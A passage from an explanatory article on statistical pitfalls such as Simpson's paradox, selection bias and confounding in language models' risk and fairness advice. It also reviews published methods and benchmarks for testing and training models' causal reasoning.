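This is Simpson's paradox, and the right row again depends on the question. To find out whether departments treated similar men and women differently, we should compare them within each department. A model that used the bottom row to recommend bias training for admissions staff would probably be addressing the wrong step. But if the question is whether being a woman reduced a person's chance of graduate study, the choice of department may be one of the ways it did. Bickel and his co-authors suggested that earlier schooling had steered women away from fields that require more mathematics and towards crowded ones. Comparing only within departments would leave out that effect.

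The comparison within departments is not conclusive either. If discouragement kept all but the strongest women from applying to department A, the women who did apply might have deserved an admission rate even higher than 82%. Proving discrimination there would require evidence about the applicants' qualifications.

### The Dutch research grants

The Dutch research council funded 17.7% of early-career grant applications from men and 14.9% of those from women. In an illustration accompanying their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, Du and colleagues asked language models whether these data revealed a bias in favour of men. Every model they tested answered incorrectly, according to their answer key.

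Some models attributed the raw gap to gender, but a difference between P(award | man) and P(award | woman) does not by itself show that the applicant's gender affected the reviewers. Others described the gap as a case of Simpson's paradox, with women applying in more competitive disciplines. If everyone had succeeded at the average rate for their discipline, 17.0% of the men and 15.9% of the women would have won grants, so the choice of discipline accounts for only about 1.1 points of the 2.8-point gap.

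Du and colleagues conclude that the data contain no statistical evidence of bias in any discipline. The clearest gap was in medical sciences, where 18.8% of men and 11.2% of women succeeded. Among nine disciplines, one gap of that size could easily occur by chance.

Their answer key is open to dispute, however. The statistician Casper Albers had attributed the gap to Simpson's paradox. Van der Lee and Ellemers, who first analysed the data, agree in *Reply to Albers* that the overall difference is not significant after adjusting for discipline. But they report that the size of the gap varied between disciplines more than chance would usually produce (P = 0.025), and that reviewers rated women lower than men as researchers, though not for the quality of their proposals. Both answers that Du and colleagues marked wrong therefore resemble positions that experts had taken in print, and the models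 may have been repeating them.

A careful answer would be that the success rates alone neither establish bias nor rule it out. The models instead explained a pattern that could be chance, which is a different mistake from misreading a selection condition. This test also can't show how well models detect discrimination, because it was a single question with no matching data set in which bias was real.

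Adjusting for discipline raises the same issue as adjusting for department. *Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates* includes data on more than 135,000 applicants for government research money in 2019, mostly in the EU. In disciplines where 80% of researchers were men, men's success rate was two points higher than women's and 11 points higher than the rate for all researchers in disciplines where 20% were men. Comparing people within each discipline leaves out the larger difference. This would hide discrimination if funders value some fields less because women work in them, but not if those fields simply have more applicants for the money available.

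### When equal rates hide unequal treatment

Discrimination at one step can also hide discrimination at another. The Research on Research Institute studied over 70,000 applications to eight research funders, including the Dutch council, and found no clear overall gender difference in success rates. In a post about the study, *We found no gender differences in research funding rates*, Traag explains how two biases could produce equal rates.

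Suppose universities hold women to a higher hiring standard than men, so that 80% of the women who apply for grants have strong proposals, compared with 50% of the men. Reviewers fund 30% of men's strong proposals and 10% of their ordinary ones, so men's overall success rate is 20%. If reviewers funded women's proposals at the same rates, women's overall success rate would be 26%. But if biased reviewers fund only 23% of women's strong proposals and 8% of their ordinary ones, women's overall rate is also 20%, and the funding figures look fair.

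We can't conclude from equal rates that this happened. Traag says the data can't show whether one bias is masking another and don't justify correcting the awards. Adjusting for past publications wouldn't settle the question, because earlier bias may have affected those too.

A change of procedure can provide better evidence. When the Research Council of Norway dropped compulsory interviews from one programme in 2020, women's success rate rose slightly relative to men's. Other things may have changed that year, but this is at least evidence about something a funder could do.

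### When only some outcomes are known

In practice, the bank in the first example could never fill in its whole table, because it would learn whether people repaid only if it had lent to them. It could check predictive parity but not equal opportunity, since it wouldn't know that 160 of the people it rejected in group A and 100 of those in group B would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The label is the outcome, and an earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone sees.

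Missing outcomes can make a risky policy look safe. Suppose loan officers approve applicants with no credit history only if they have held a steady job for years, and 95% of those borrowers repay. A model given only the repayment records might advise the bank to approve everyone without a credit history. The 95% is P(repaid | no history, approved by an officer), and the repayment rate could be much lower for applicants the officers turned down.

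Auditing one group more than another can also make that group look more dishonest. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims from each of two districts, and 50 claims in each are fraudulent. The office audits a random 20% of claims from the north and 80% from the south. On average it finds 10 frauds in the north and 40 in the south, so 80% of known frauds come from the south. A model might attribute this to something about southerners and recommend even more audits there, which would make the imbalance in the records worse. Dividing the frauds found by the number of audits gives 5% in both districts (10 of 200 and 40 of 800). This correction works because the office chose claims at random within each district. If auditors picked claims that looked suspicious, the rates could differ even when fraud was equally common.

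An organisation can learn about the missing outcomes by making some decisions at random. The office could audit a random sample of all claims, and a bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, if it can afford the losses. If an organisation assigns cases to decision-makers at random, it can also learn from the outcomes of people whom the more lenient ones approved, since stricter colleagues would have rejected some of them.

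### Checking a model's reply

The same figures can lead to either of the two opposite mistakes. Suppose a firm pays senior staff $80,000 and junior staff $50,000. Sixty of its 100 men and 30 of its 100 women are senior. Men earn $68,000 on average and women $59,000, although pay is equal within each grade. Someone asks a model whether the firm discriminates against women.

In one version of the request, managers decide whom to promote, and outside reviewers who read the staff files with names removed judged equal numbers of men and women ready for senior posts. Replying that there is no discrimination because pay is equal within each grade would explain away a real problem, since comparing pay within grades conditions on promotion, which is the biased step. The firm should look at how its managers choose whom to promote.

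In the other version, promotion is automatic after ten years, and fewer of the women have worked there that long. In that case, the $9,000 gap is not evidence that the firm's current pay or promotion rules treat women worse, and advising the firm to replace the managers who handle promotions would be a mistake. A careful adviser would ask why the firm has fewer long-serving women, since it may have hired few women ten years ago or driven many of them out.

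## How to check advice on risk

A count of people who were harmed means little until it is divided by the number of people who could have been harmed. Advice on risk often mixes up three quantities: the share of harmed people who had a given exposure, the risk of harm among people with that exposure, and the change in risk that the exposure causes.

### A hospital where most patients are vaccinated

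Suppose 90,000 people in a city are vaccinated against a disease and 10,000 are not. Over one winter, the disease puts 180 vaccinated people and 100 unvaccinated people in the hospital. A newspaper reports that 64% of these patients (180 of 280) are vaccinated, and a reader asks a language model whether to skip the vaccine.

The 64% is P(vaccinated | hospital), the share of people who were vaccinated under the selection condition "among people in hospital". It would help a nurse guess whether the next patient is vaccinated. The reader needs P(hospital | vaccinated), the risk that a vaccinated person ends up in hospital, which was 180 of 90,000, or 0.2%. For unvaccinated people the risk was 100 of 10,000, or 1%, so vaccinated people had an 80% lower risk. Confusing the two probabilities is called inverting the conditional, and people make the same mistake with mammograms.

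Vaccinated people fill most of the beds because they make up most of the city. The table keeps both risks the same and changes only how many of the city's 100,000 people are vaccinated.

| Vaccinated share of the city | Vaccinated patients | Unvaccinated patients | Vaccinated share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| 90% | 180 | 100 | 64% |
| 99% | 198 | 10 | 95% |

As more people get the vaccine, the vaccinated share of patients rises towards 100% while the number of patients falls from 600 to 208. A rising share is therefore not evidence that the vaccine is failing.

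Someone who knows only the two percentages can still compare the risks, by dividing the odds of being vaccinated in hospital by the odds in the city:

relative risk = (64.3 / 35.7) / (90 / 10) = 0.2

### Whether the 80% is an effect

The 80% comes from comparing people who got the vaccine with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) explains that a risk factor and an outcome can go together because the factor affects the outcome, but also because of chance, the outcome affecting the factor, a confounder, or how people entered the data.

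Chance is easy to rule out because the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 74% to 84%. Illness could affect vaccination if doctors postpone the injection for people who are already unwell, some of whom would then reach hospital unvaccinated. Hospitals will also find more cases among unvaccinated patients if they test them for the disease more often. If the city actually has 20,000 unvaccinated residents, not 10,000, their risk is 0.5% and the reduction is only 60%.

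Confounding could bias the figure upward or downward. The two invented breakdowns below add up to the same totals, 180 of 90,000 and 100 of 10,000.

| Breakdown | Vaccinated people in hospital | Unvaccinated people in hospital | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By age: older | 168 of 42,000 (0.4%) | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 90% |
| By age: younger | 12 of 48,000 (0.025%) | 20 of 8,000 (0.25%) | 90% |
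| By health: good | 72 of 72,000 (0.1%) | 4 of 2,000 (0.2%) | 50% |
| By health: poor | 108 of 18,000 (0.6%) | 96 of 8,000 (1.2%) | 50% |

If age is the only common cause, the vaccine cuts the risk by 90%, and the raw figure of 80% is too low because older people were more likely to get vaccinated. If the only common cause is health instead, the true reduction is 50%, and the raw figure is too high because healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated. In a real city both would probably matter, so an analyst would have to adjust for them together. If a reduction near 80% remained after careful adjustment for age, health and the timing of vaccination, dismissing it as "only a correlation" would be an over-correction.

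Even if the vaccine really does cut admissions by 80%, whether a particular person should have it also depends on their starting risk. At a starting risk of 1%, the vaccine prevents 800 admissions per 100,000 people. At 0.01%, it prevents eight, and a rare side effect could outweigh that benefit.

### The patients whom asthma seemed to protect

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one model, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

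The pattern in the records was real. Doctors considered pneumonia dangerous in people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk about the same project, people with asthma probably also noticed trouble with their breathing sooner and sought help earlier. So asthma may have lowered the risk of death in those hospitals because it led to faster and more intensive care. But it would have been a mistake to use that low risk to decide who gets the care.

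Some invented figures show what would follow.

| 1,000 pneumonia patients | Deaths under existing care | Deaths if all were sent home | Deaths prevented by admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 50 | 200 | 150 |
| Without asthma | 110 | 130 | 20 |

A model trained on the records would score the asthma patients as lower risk, at 5% against 11%. If a hospital used the scores to send its lowest-risk patients home, it would send the asthma patients home, and 150 more of them would die. The score is accurate only while doctors keep treating asthma patients as they did before.

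*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes the project's intended target as the risk of death if every patient received the same quality of care. That target would rank these two groups correctly, since asthma patients have the higher risk at home. It can still fail for a patient with a 40% chance of dying at home and a 39% chance in hospital, who is at high risk but gains little from a bed. The right quantity for deciding admission is the difference between P(death | do(send home)) and P(death | do(admit)), which is in the last column of the table.

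Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem, because the patients held back for testing had received the same kind of care as those in the training data. Neural networks were the most accurate models on one data set. Given a patient who died and one who survived, they gave the higher risk score to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team still chose logistic regression because, although it too had learned that asthma lowers risk, anyone could see the asthma term and change it. The neural networks could have learned other such patterns that no one could see. Caruana and colleagues imagine one in which pregnant women also get aggressive treatment, so the network learns to recommend sending them home.

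Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients with a model that adds up values from separate graphs, mostly one for each fact about the patient. The asthma pattern reappeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before removing either graph. Patients without a blood urea measurement also had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy, so cancelling the test would not make anyone safer.

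The simplest fix is to set the asthma term to zero, but this treats patients with asthma as having average risk when their untreated risk is higher. Removing asthma from the training data might not help much either, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related entries such as wheezing. A person who gives a language model a hospital's death rates and asks whom to send home should therefore also say what treatment each group received. If they leave this out, a good reply would include a question about it.

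### Who got a COVID-19 test

The hospital in the pneumonia case had a record of each patient the model was meant to describe, but the records used in early COVID-19 research left most people out. Griffith and colleagues describe a simplified version of British testing up to late April 2020, in which only front-line health workers and people ill enough to need hospital care could get a test.

Suppose that 10,000 health workers and 100,000 other people catch the virus, and that 10% of the health workers become severely ill because of heavier exposure, compared with 5% of the others. All the health workers get tested, but only the 5,000 severely ill people among the others do. In the test records, 10% of infected health workers are severely ill, against 100% of everyone else. A language model given those records might conclude that hospital work protects people and advise against spending more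 on masks for staff, even though the health workers' risk is twice as high. The comparison is misleading because both hospital work and severe illness lead to testing. Weighting can't correct it, since the records include none of the other people who had milder cases.

Real testing was less clear-cut but still highly selective. When Griffith and colleagues examined UK Biobank, a large health study, 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had COVID-19 test data. Of the 2,556 characteristics they checked, 811 were associated with having been tested, including diet, air pollution and blood pressure. Any of these could therefore appear related to infection among the tested participants without affecting it.

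ACE inhibitors are a common type of drug for high blood pressure. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people on these drugs were about twice as likely to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19, even after adjustment for age, sex, weight, diabetes and heart disease. In an earlier, smaller set of the app's data, the odds ratio was above four. Among users who had been tested, the drugs looked mildly protective, though the evidence for any link was weak. Patients who stopped taking their tablets because of the link with symptoms would have lost a treatment with known benefits, and medical guidelines continued to recommend the drugs.

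The app's researchers showed that uneven participation could fully explain the association, but they didn't show that it did. Griffith and colleagues likewise calculated what selection could do, using a case where 27% of the population smokes but only 5% of the sample does. They assumed that smoking has no effect on infection and tried many patterns of selection. In 40% of those patterns, smoking appeared to at least double or halve the odds of infection. This doesn't mean there was a 40% chance that selection explained the reports of smoking as protective, because nobody knows how likely each pattern was.

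Studies of people admitted to hospital with COVID-19 also have the problem Berkson described. A simple check is to compare the sample with the whole population on age, health and whatever else is known. A large difference is a warning of bias, but a close match doesn't rule it out, because the people in the sample may differ in something nobody measured.

Selected records can still be good for forecasting. If the same things determine who gets tested in London and in the north-east of England, a model that predicts test results in one place should work in the other. It would do worse at predicting infection among people who never get tested.

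### When a model's own figures don't add up

Users often have no records at all and ask a model to supply the risks. One check needs no outside data. The risk for a whole population must equal the average of the risks in its subgroups, weighted by their size. In the vaccination example,

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.28%

so a model that puts the two groups' risks at 0.2% and 1%, accepts that 90% of people are vaccinated, and gives 0.5% for the city must be wrong somewhere.

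Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, ran this check on leading models. They repeatedly split a population in two, described each subgroup in a prompt, and combined the model's estimates for the subgroups into an estimate for the whole population. The combined estimates often differed from each other and from the model's direct estimate. When the models answered as members of a described group, combining estimates for small groups often gave a result closer to data from real people than the direct estimate. Wolf and colleagues call this the macro fallacy, and suggest that the models have relevant information about the subgroups but don't reliably use it when asked about the whole population.

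The size of the problem depends on the task. *Same Place, Different Answer* (Shah, Joshi and Joshi, 2026) asked models for the populations of 30 census areas near Chicago and, separately, of the smaller areas inside them. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, the sum of the parts differed from the model's own total by a median of about 12%, roughly twice what random variation between answers would produce. With more reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers varied less from one attempt to the next, but the sums matched the totals no better. This is probably because a model unsure about a place guesses near the typical size, which is sensible for each place alone but makes the sum too high in an area with many parts.

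*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on problems that supplied the evidence. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points, on average, of the figures implied by their other answers. Some of the other five models did clearly worse. Five problems included a full table of counts and a known confounder, and on these the models' answers for P(Y|do(X)) nearly always agreed with the back-door formula. But the models were explicitly asked for that quantity, and someone seeking advice may not ask for it.

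Potash found that each model's less consistent answers also tended to be less accurate, so a large gap is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which figure to trust. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) had two systems sort customers' requests, either directly or by first judging the broad category. Judging the category first raised one system's accuracy by 21.3 percentage points and lowered the other's by 22.9. When a risk matters, it is safer to look up the figures.

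Figures that agree with each other can still be wrong. Shah and colleagues also estimated populations by multiplying each area's size by the county's average density. Those estimates add up perfectly but were wrong by a median of 62%. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that errors in subgroups can also cancel out. If the true rates in two equal groups are 80% and 20%, a model that swaps them still gets the overall 50% right. Consistent risks also may not measure a causal effect. The vaccination figures of 0.2%, 1% and 0.28% fit together whether the vaccine cuts the risk by 90% or by half.

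### What readers take from "link" and "increases risk"

A careful adviser might describe the lower risk among vaccinated people as a "link", to avoid claiming a cause. Readers may not notice the difference. In an Arizona State University experiment that Busch reported in November 2026, participants agreed at similar rates with claims about autism and Tylenol, a painkiller, whether the claim stated "a mere link", "increases risk" or "causes". The researchers had expected agreement to fall as the claims got stronger. Only participants with a college degree came closer to that pattern, because they were less likely to agree with "causes".

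The experiment followed news coverage of a survey by KFF, an American health research organisation. KFF's release, *Poll* (2025), uses all three phrases. The headline is about whether the painkiller "causes" autism, while the text mentions a warning that it "can increase the risk" and then the claim of "such a link".

The participants may have been giving their opinion of Tylenol regardless of the verb, and the experiment didn't test what they would do. The result is still a reason to doubt that "linked to" will stop a reader from acting as if the link were causal. Language models readily add a plausible mechanism, which could make this worse because, according to *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, explaining a correlation can lead readers to believe in a cause.

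Advice is clearer when the model gives the counts and then explains what they don't show. It could tell the newspaper's reader: "Last winter, 20 in every 10,000 vaccinated people went to hospital, compared with 100 in every 10,000 unvaccinated people. These counts don't show how much of the difference the vaccine made, because the two groups may differ in age and health." If a randomised trial has measured the vaccine's effect, the model should give that result first, because a reader who hears only about the weaknesses of the hospital counts may decide that nobody knows whether the vaccine works.

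## How to correct and train a model

Checking advice by hand takes time, and people who can do it well may not need the advice. Developers can instead use prompts, automatic checks or further training to change what a model does before it answers. Most published work on these methods concerns causal reasoning in general. No one is known to have trained a model on pairs of requests that differ only in a selection condition.

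### Writing down the causes first

CausalCoT, a chain-of-thought prompt published with the CLadder benchmark, has a model set out the causal graph, identify the type of question and write the question in symbols before calculating anything. For the clinic's request, the model would have to write P(recovery | do(drug)) and could then detect that the figures are for a different quantity.

Models lost accuracy when Yu and Zhou replaced familiar variable names with neutral ones, and CausalCoT prompting did not make up for the loss. A simpler structured prompt and a few worked examples narrowed the gap between the two versions, but mainly because smaller models got worse at the familiar one. The prompts also led to more replies with no readable answer. The share was at most 0.5% without them, as much as 12% with the two simpler prompts, and higher still with CausalCoT.

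A stricter method has worked better. Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, split the work into two turns. In the first, the model fills in a form that lists the variables, which pairs are directly connected, which variables are colliders, and which arrows have a settled direction. In the second, it checks the claim against the completed form. They used Corr2Cause, where a claim counts as true only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the stated correlations. For example, if we know only that A and B are correlated, A could cause B or B could cause A, so neither claim counts as true.

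The table shows one run of Qwen3.5-27B on 180 true and 982 false claims. All three methods included detailed instructions for working out the graph.

| Method | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in one turn | 61 | 27 |
| Write an analysis in prose, then answer | 52 | 71 |
| Fill in the form, then answer | 28 | 20 |

Writing prose in the extra turn made the model accept far more false claims, so the extra turn doesn't explain the improvement. Over three runs, the form corrected 141 of the one-turn method's errors and introduced 62 new ones. The gain was smaller for models already good at the task. GPT-5.4-mini's F1 score, which combines the share of true claims it accepts with the share of accepted claims that are true, rose only from 85.4 to 88.6.

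The model also relied on the contents of the form. When Sun and colleagues hid the original facts and swapped in a graph that implied the opposite answer, the model gave the opposite answer 90% of the time. A wrong graph will therefore usually lead to a wrong answer, and most of the remaining errors came from building the graph. Corr2Cause supplies every fact the graph requires, but a clinic manager rarely does, so the model has to think of reasons why patients come in for check-ups. The form would also need a new entry for selection conditions, stating which variable determines who is in the figures.

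Choosing the right analysis helps a great deal but isn't enough. In *CausalVerify*, Zhang, Parra and Correia (2026) had nine models commit to a study design before seeing the data. With the models' own designs, 15.0% of the analyses recovered both the correct estimate and its standard error. Replacing those designs with the correct ones raised this to only 51.5%.

### Checking candidate answers against a causal graph

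Developers often have a model answer a question several times and then take the most common answer. This can fail when a question has several right answers, as Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, show with a simple example. Someone asks which variables to hold fixed, and four different sets would be valid. The model gives each valid set 15% of the time and the same invalid set 40% of the time. The invalid set tends to win the vote, and asking more times only makes this more certain. A program that can recognise a valid set needs to find just one. With eight attempts, the chance that at least one is valid is

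1 − 0.4^8 = 99.9%.

The program CALVER requires that each attempt include its graph, the question, its strategy, the operations it used, the computed result and the final answer. It tests whether the strategy is valid for the graph, for example by checking that the chosen variables block every back-door path. It also recalculates any number and checks that the answer follows from it. CALVER then returns the attempt that passes the most checks, or the earliest one if several tie.

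On questions from CLEAR, a benchmark about causal graphs, CALVER chose a correct answer 42.1% of the time, compared with about 31% for picking the most common answer, 27% for using another language model as judge, and 23.5% for checking only the format. Among 576 sets of attempts that contained at least one valid answer, CALVER corrected 197 of the errors made by picking the most common answer and introduced 54 new ones. The checks add about 7% to the compute needed to generate eight attempts, but generating eight attempts takes much more compute than generating one.

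These questions came with a graph, and CALVER applied the same test of validity to it as the graders did. When the model had to build the graph from a story, which is harder, CALVER was right 50.9% of the time and the vote was right 33.3% of the time. Extracting one graph and solving the problem exactly can work better than checking several attempts. In a separate test where the text stated each causal link, this method was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for CALVER. The two methods did about equally well on stories with distracting details.

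Vaidya and colleagues proved that an answer which passes a strict version of the checks leads to the right decision if the graph and the probabilities in the data are correct. A selection condition can break the second assumption. In the clinic's April request, a coin decided who got the drug, so a model might draw a single arrow from the drug to recovery. This graph has no back door, so holding nothing fixed is a valid strategy. The program would recalculate 60% − 70% = −10 points, find that the model's number matches, and approve the advice to stop prescribing. It could catch the error only if the graph included coming in for a check-up, with arrows to it from both the drug and recovery, and the program's input specified that every figure comes from people who came in.

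### Teaching the rules of causation

An early training method, from 2024, taught models individual rules. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, generated 175,000 short examples of the kind "A causes B. B causes C. Does A cause C? Yes." Another set taught d-separation, the rule for reading off a graph which variables are unrelated once others, including colliders, are held fixed. The training loss was

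−log P(correct label | facts, question),

so the only thing that counted was how much probability the model gave to the correct "yes" or "no".

The training examples used chains of three to six variables, and the tests used larger, more complex graphs. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered d-separation questions at about chance. Afterward, it answered 80% correctly on branching graphs with five variables and 67% on those with twelve. More varied training examples also helped. Among small models that learned the chain rule from scratch, one that had seen only arrows pointing the same way scored 61% on the largest graphs in a mixed test, while one that had also seen reversed arrows scored 76%.

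The rules carried over less well to Corr2Cause. Learning the chain rule raised the F1 score from 0.18 to 0.37, but learning d-separation raised it only to 0.20, although the benchmark depends heavily on that rule. Both trained models were right about 70% of the time, while always answering "no" would be right about 85% of the time. So a model can learn a rule about colliders and still not use it when a problem requires it.

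### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, used 8,000 training questions for each of Pearl's three levels. Every question described a graph of ten yes-or-no variables with all its probabilities and asked for another probability. The reward was

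reward = 0.8 × (answer correct) + 0.2 × (format correct),

where a correct answer had to match to two decimal places.

Lu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with training models to give the answer directly. On questions about observations and interventions, reinforcement learning worked better for models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. These models also did better on levels they hadn't trained on. The 3-billion-parameter model usually failed when it tried to reason, and training taught it to skip the reasoning and guess. Counterfactual questions remained difficult for models of every size.

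This comparison mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of reasoning, because only the models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before answering. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned also beat the directly trained one on questions about observations and interventions. After reinforcement learning, the larger models' written reasoning contained fewer errors in deriving the formula, a category that includes treating an intervention as an observation. That mistake is close to the one behind the confusion, but the published counts don't separate it from the other errors. Another language model counted the errors, and its results matched a human check in 25 of 30 cases.

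Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, compared five training methods on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Each method used about 3,500 questions about calculating numerical effects in small causal systems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked solutions. DPO and KTO use fixed collections of good and bad solutions, which DPO compares in pairs and KTO labels separately. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning that reward the model's own correct answers. PPO compares each attempt with a prediction of how well the model will do, while GRPO compares it with other attempts at the same question.

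| Training | CaLM benchmark | Must adjust for a common cause | Irrelevant facts added | Needed facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief initial training only | 51.0% | 39.2% | 50.1% | 51.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.2% | 53.9% | 66.3% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 52.4% | 39.0% | 48.3% | 55.3% |
| KTO | 57.4% | 38.2% | 51.3% | 56.6% |
| PPO | 92.1% | 80.8% | 88.9% | 78.2% |
| GRPO | 93.5% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 86.5% |

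Another test removed the line that named the quantity to calculate, such as the effect of a treatment on those who received it. Accuracy fell by 30.7 points after supervised fine-tuning but by an average of only 3.2 points after PPO and GRPO. A model that had only imitated solutions seemed to depend on being told which quantity to calculate, and people asking for advice seldom name it.

OpenAI's o3, without this training, scored 55.4% on CaLM. That comparison makes the trained models look better than they are, because Chen and colleagues built their training questions by the same method as the benchmark. Errors in the answer key may also widen the gap. In the example training question in their paper, appearance is "high" in 43.58% of cases with low traffic congestion and 5.11% of cases with high congestion, and nothing confounds the two. The question is whether "high" appearance would have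 been more likely in the low-congestion cases if congestion had been high. It would have been much less likely, but the answer in the key is "Yes". On questions of this type, o3 scored 30% and the GRPO model 90%. If many answers in the key are wrong in the same way, part of that gap comes from the GRPO model having learned to give those wrong answers.

The test in the table's last column is relevant to the April request, where the figures can't settle the question. But it was the only test whose prompt offered the reply that information was missing, and every question in it seems to have lacked something, so a model that always gave this reply would have scored 100%. A fair test would also offer the reply for questions that include all the information needed.

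### Practising on simulated systems

Training of this kind needs many questions with reliable answers. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small causal systems as computer programs, adding one variable at a time and checking that the program still ran. Changing a variable and running the program gives the true result of that change. The model being trained then attempted questions about the system, and the researchers fine-tuned it only on solutions that reached the right answer. Training started with systems of two variables and moved up to eight.

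The training systems used invented four-letter names, so the model could not rely on what it knew about the subject. Astorga and colleagues then tested the model on new systems with invented names and on systems with medical names. To count as correct, an answer generally had to give the right value for every variable.

| Model | Invented names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
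| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, untrained | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The gain on medical names was about half as large, and a newer model of similar size did better on them with no special training. Someone who needs good medical advice now would get more from a better model than from training an old one this way. The method doesn't require a stronger model to write the simulators, since a 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much from simulators it wrote itself as from GPT-5's.

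In these tests, the model received the whole system as a program or a full description, so it never had to work out what causes what or who was missing from the data. A simulator could test this too by generating a whole population, applying a filter, and showing the model only the cases that passed. Because the simulator also contains the missing cases, it could calculate an act's actual effect.

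### Similar wording with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) comes closest to training on matched pairs. It pairs questions about the same three things. In one pair, the first question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and the second is whether the monsoon season will cause an increase in both (yes). In other pairs, the answer to the first kind of question is "yes", so a model can't infer the answer from the form of the question.

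The answer changes within the pair because the two questions are about different causal relations, not because of the selection condition "during the monsoon season." In each pair about colliders, one question is whether A causes B in the context of C, and the other is whether A and B each cause C. Neither question presents a misleading correlation from cases where C is present, so the model gets no practice in resisting one.

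Wang and colleagues put one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so a model that matched a test question to the most similar training question would tend to get it wrong. They trained Llama 3.2 3B in three ways. The first used only the answers. The second also used written reasoning, and every word of it counted in the loss. The third began like the second but gradually stopped counting the reasoning, starting with its earliest words, to encourage the model to reason internally.

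| Training | Common cause | Causal chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Full reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning gradually dropped | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Training on answers alone barely helped, but including the reasoning helped a great deal. However, a model could do well on the test without being able to judge a new subject, because each test question concerns the same three things as a training question, and the training reasoning states how those things are related. For example, the model could remember that umbrella sales don't cause traffic jams. It could also get a perfect score by remembering each training answer and reversing it.

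The researchers also placed the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example. Accuracy fell by an average of 16.1 points for the model trained on full reasoning and 9.2 points for the one whose reasoning was gradually dropped. The researchers take this as a sign that the second model relied less on wording. However, its training stopped counting the earliest words first, and the irrelevant passage came at the start, so the method had a built-in advantage.

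### When correlation and effect point in opposite directions

It seems reasonable to expect a model to learn about causes if its training data include more results of interventions. Xun (2026) tested this in *Evidence-Type Competition*, using artificial worlds where a common cause makes the correlation between two variables opposite in sign to the effect of one on the other, as with the earlier drug that seemed to help overall but harmed both men and women. The variables were numbered, and the records didn't label any of them as the common cause.

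Xun trained small models from scratch on questions of the form "if someone sets X to this value, what will Y be?" Each prompt began with a few records from the same world. Observational records showed what the variables did on their own, and intervention records showed what happened when someone set X. After training, Xun asked about five values of X in each of 50 worlds and checked whether the predicted Y rose, fell or stayed almost flat. The correct answer in all 50 worlds was that Y rises.

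Xun used only observational records in the prompts and raised the share of intervention examples in training from zero to 100%. The predicted effect more than doubled in size, but its direction did not improve. Xun then varied the kind of records in the prompts and trained a separate model for each kind, still using only intervention examples for training.

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Almost flat | Reversed |
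|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 of 50 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 of 50 | 13 | 19 |
| Intervention only | 41 of 50 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is the least surprising, because a few observational records can't reveal the direction of an effect when a hidden common cause works against it. The second row is more informative, because those prompts also contained intervention records that showed the correct direction. But the three models were trained differently, so the table alone can't show whether the model in the second row failed to learn from interventions or failed to use what it had learned.

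Xun tested this by removing the observational records from that model's prompts, with no further training. The model then got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. On average, its predicted effects rose from −0.09 to 0.56 times the true effect. Doubling the number of intervention records while keeping the observational ones didn't help. So the model had learned to use intervention records, but the observational records stopped it from doing so.

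The model became less accurate as more observational records were added to the prompt. In 37 worlds where it gave readable answers throughout, it was right in 31 with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four. It reversed the effect in one, three and 11 of those worlds, respectively. The longer prompt wasn't the main reason. In another comparison, covering 33 worlds, the model reversed the effect in nine when the prompt contained real observational records but in only one when zeros replaced their values.

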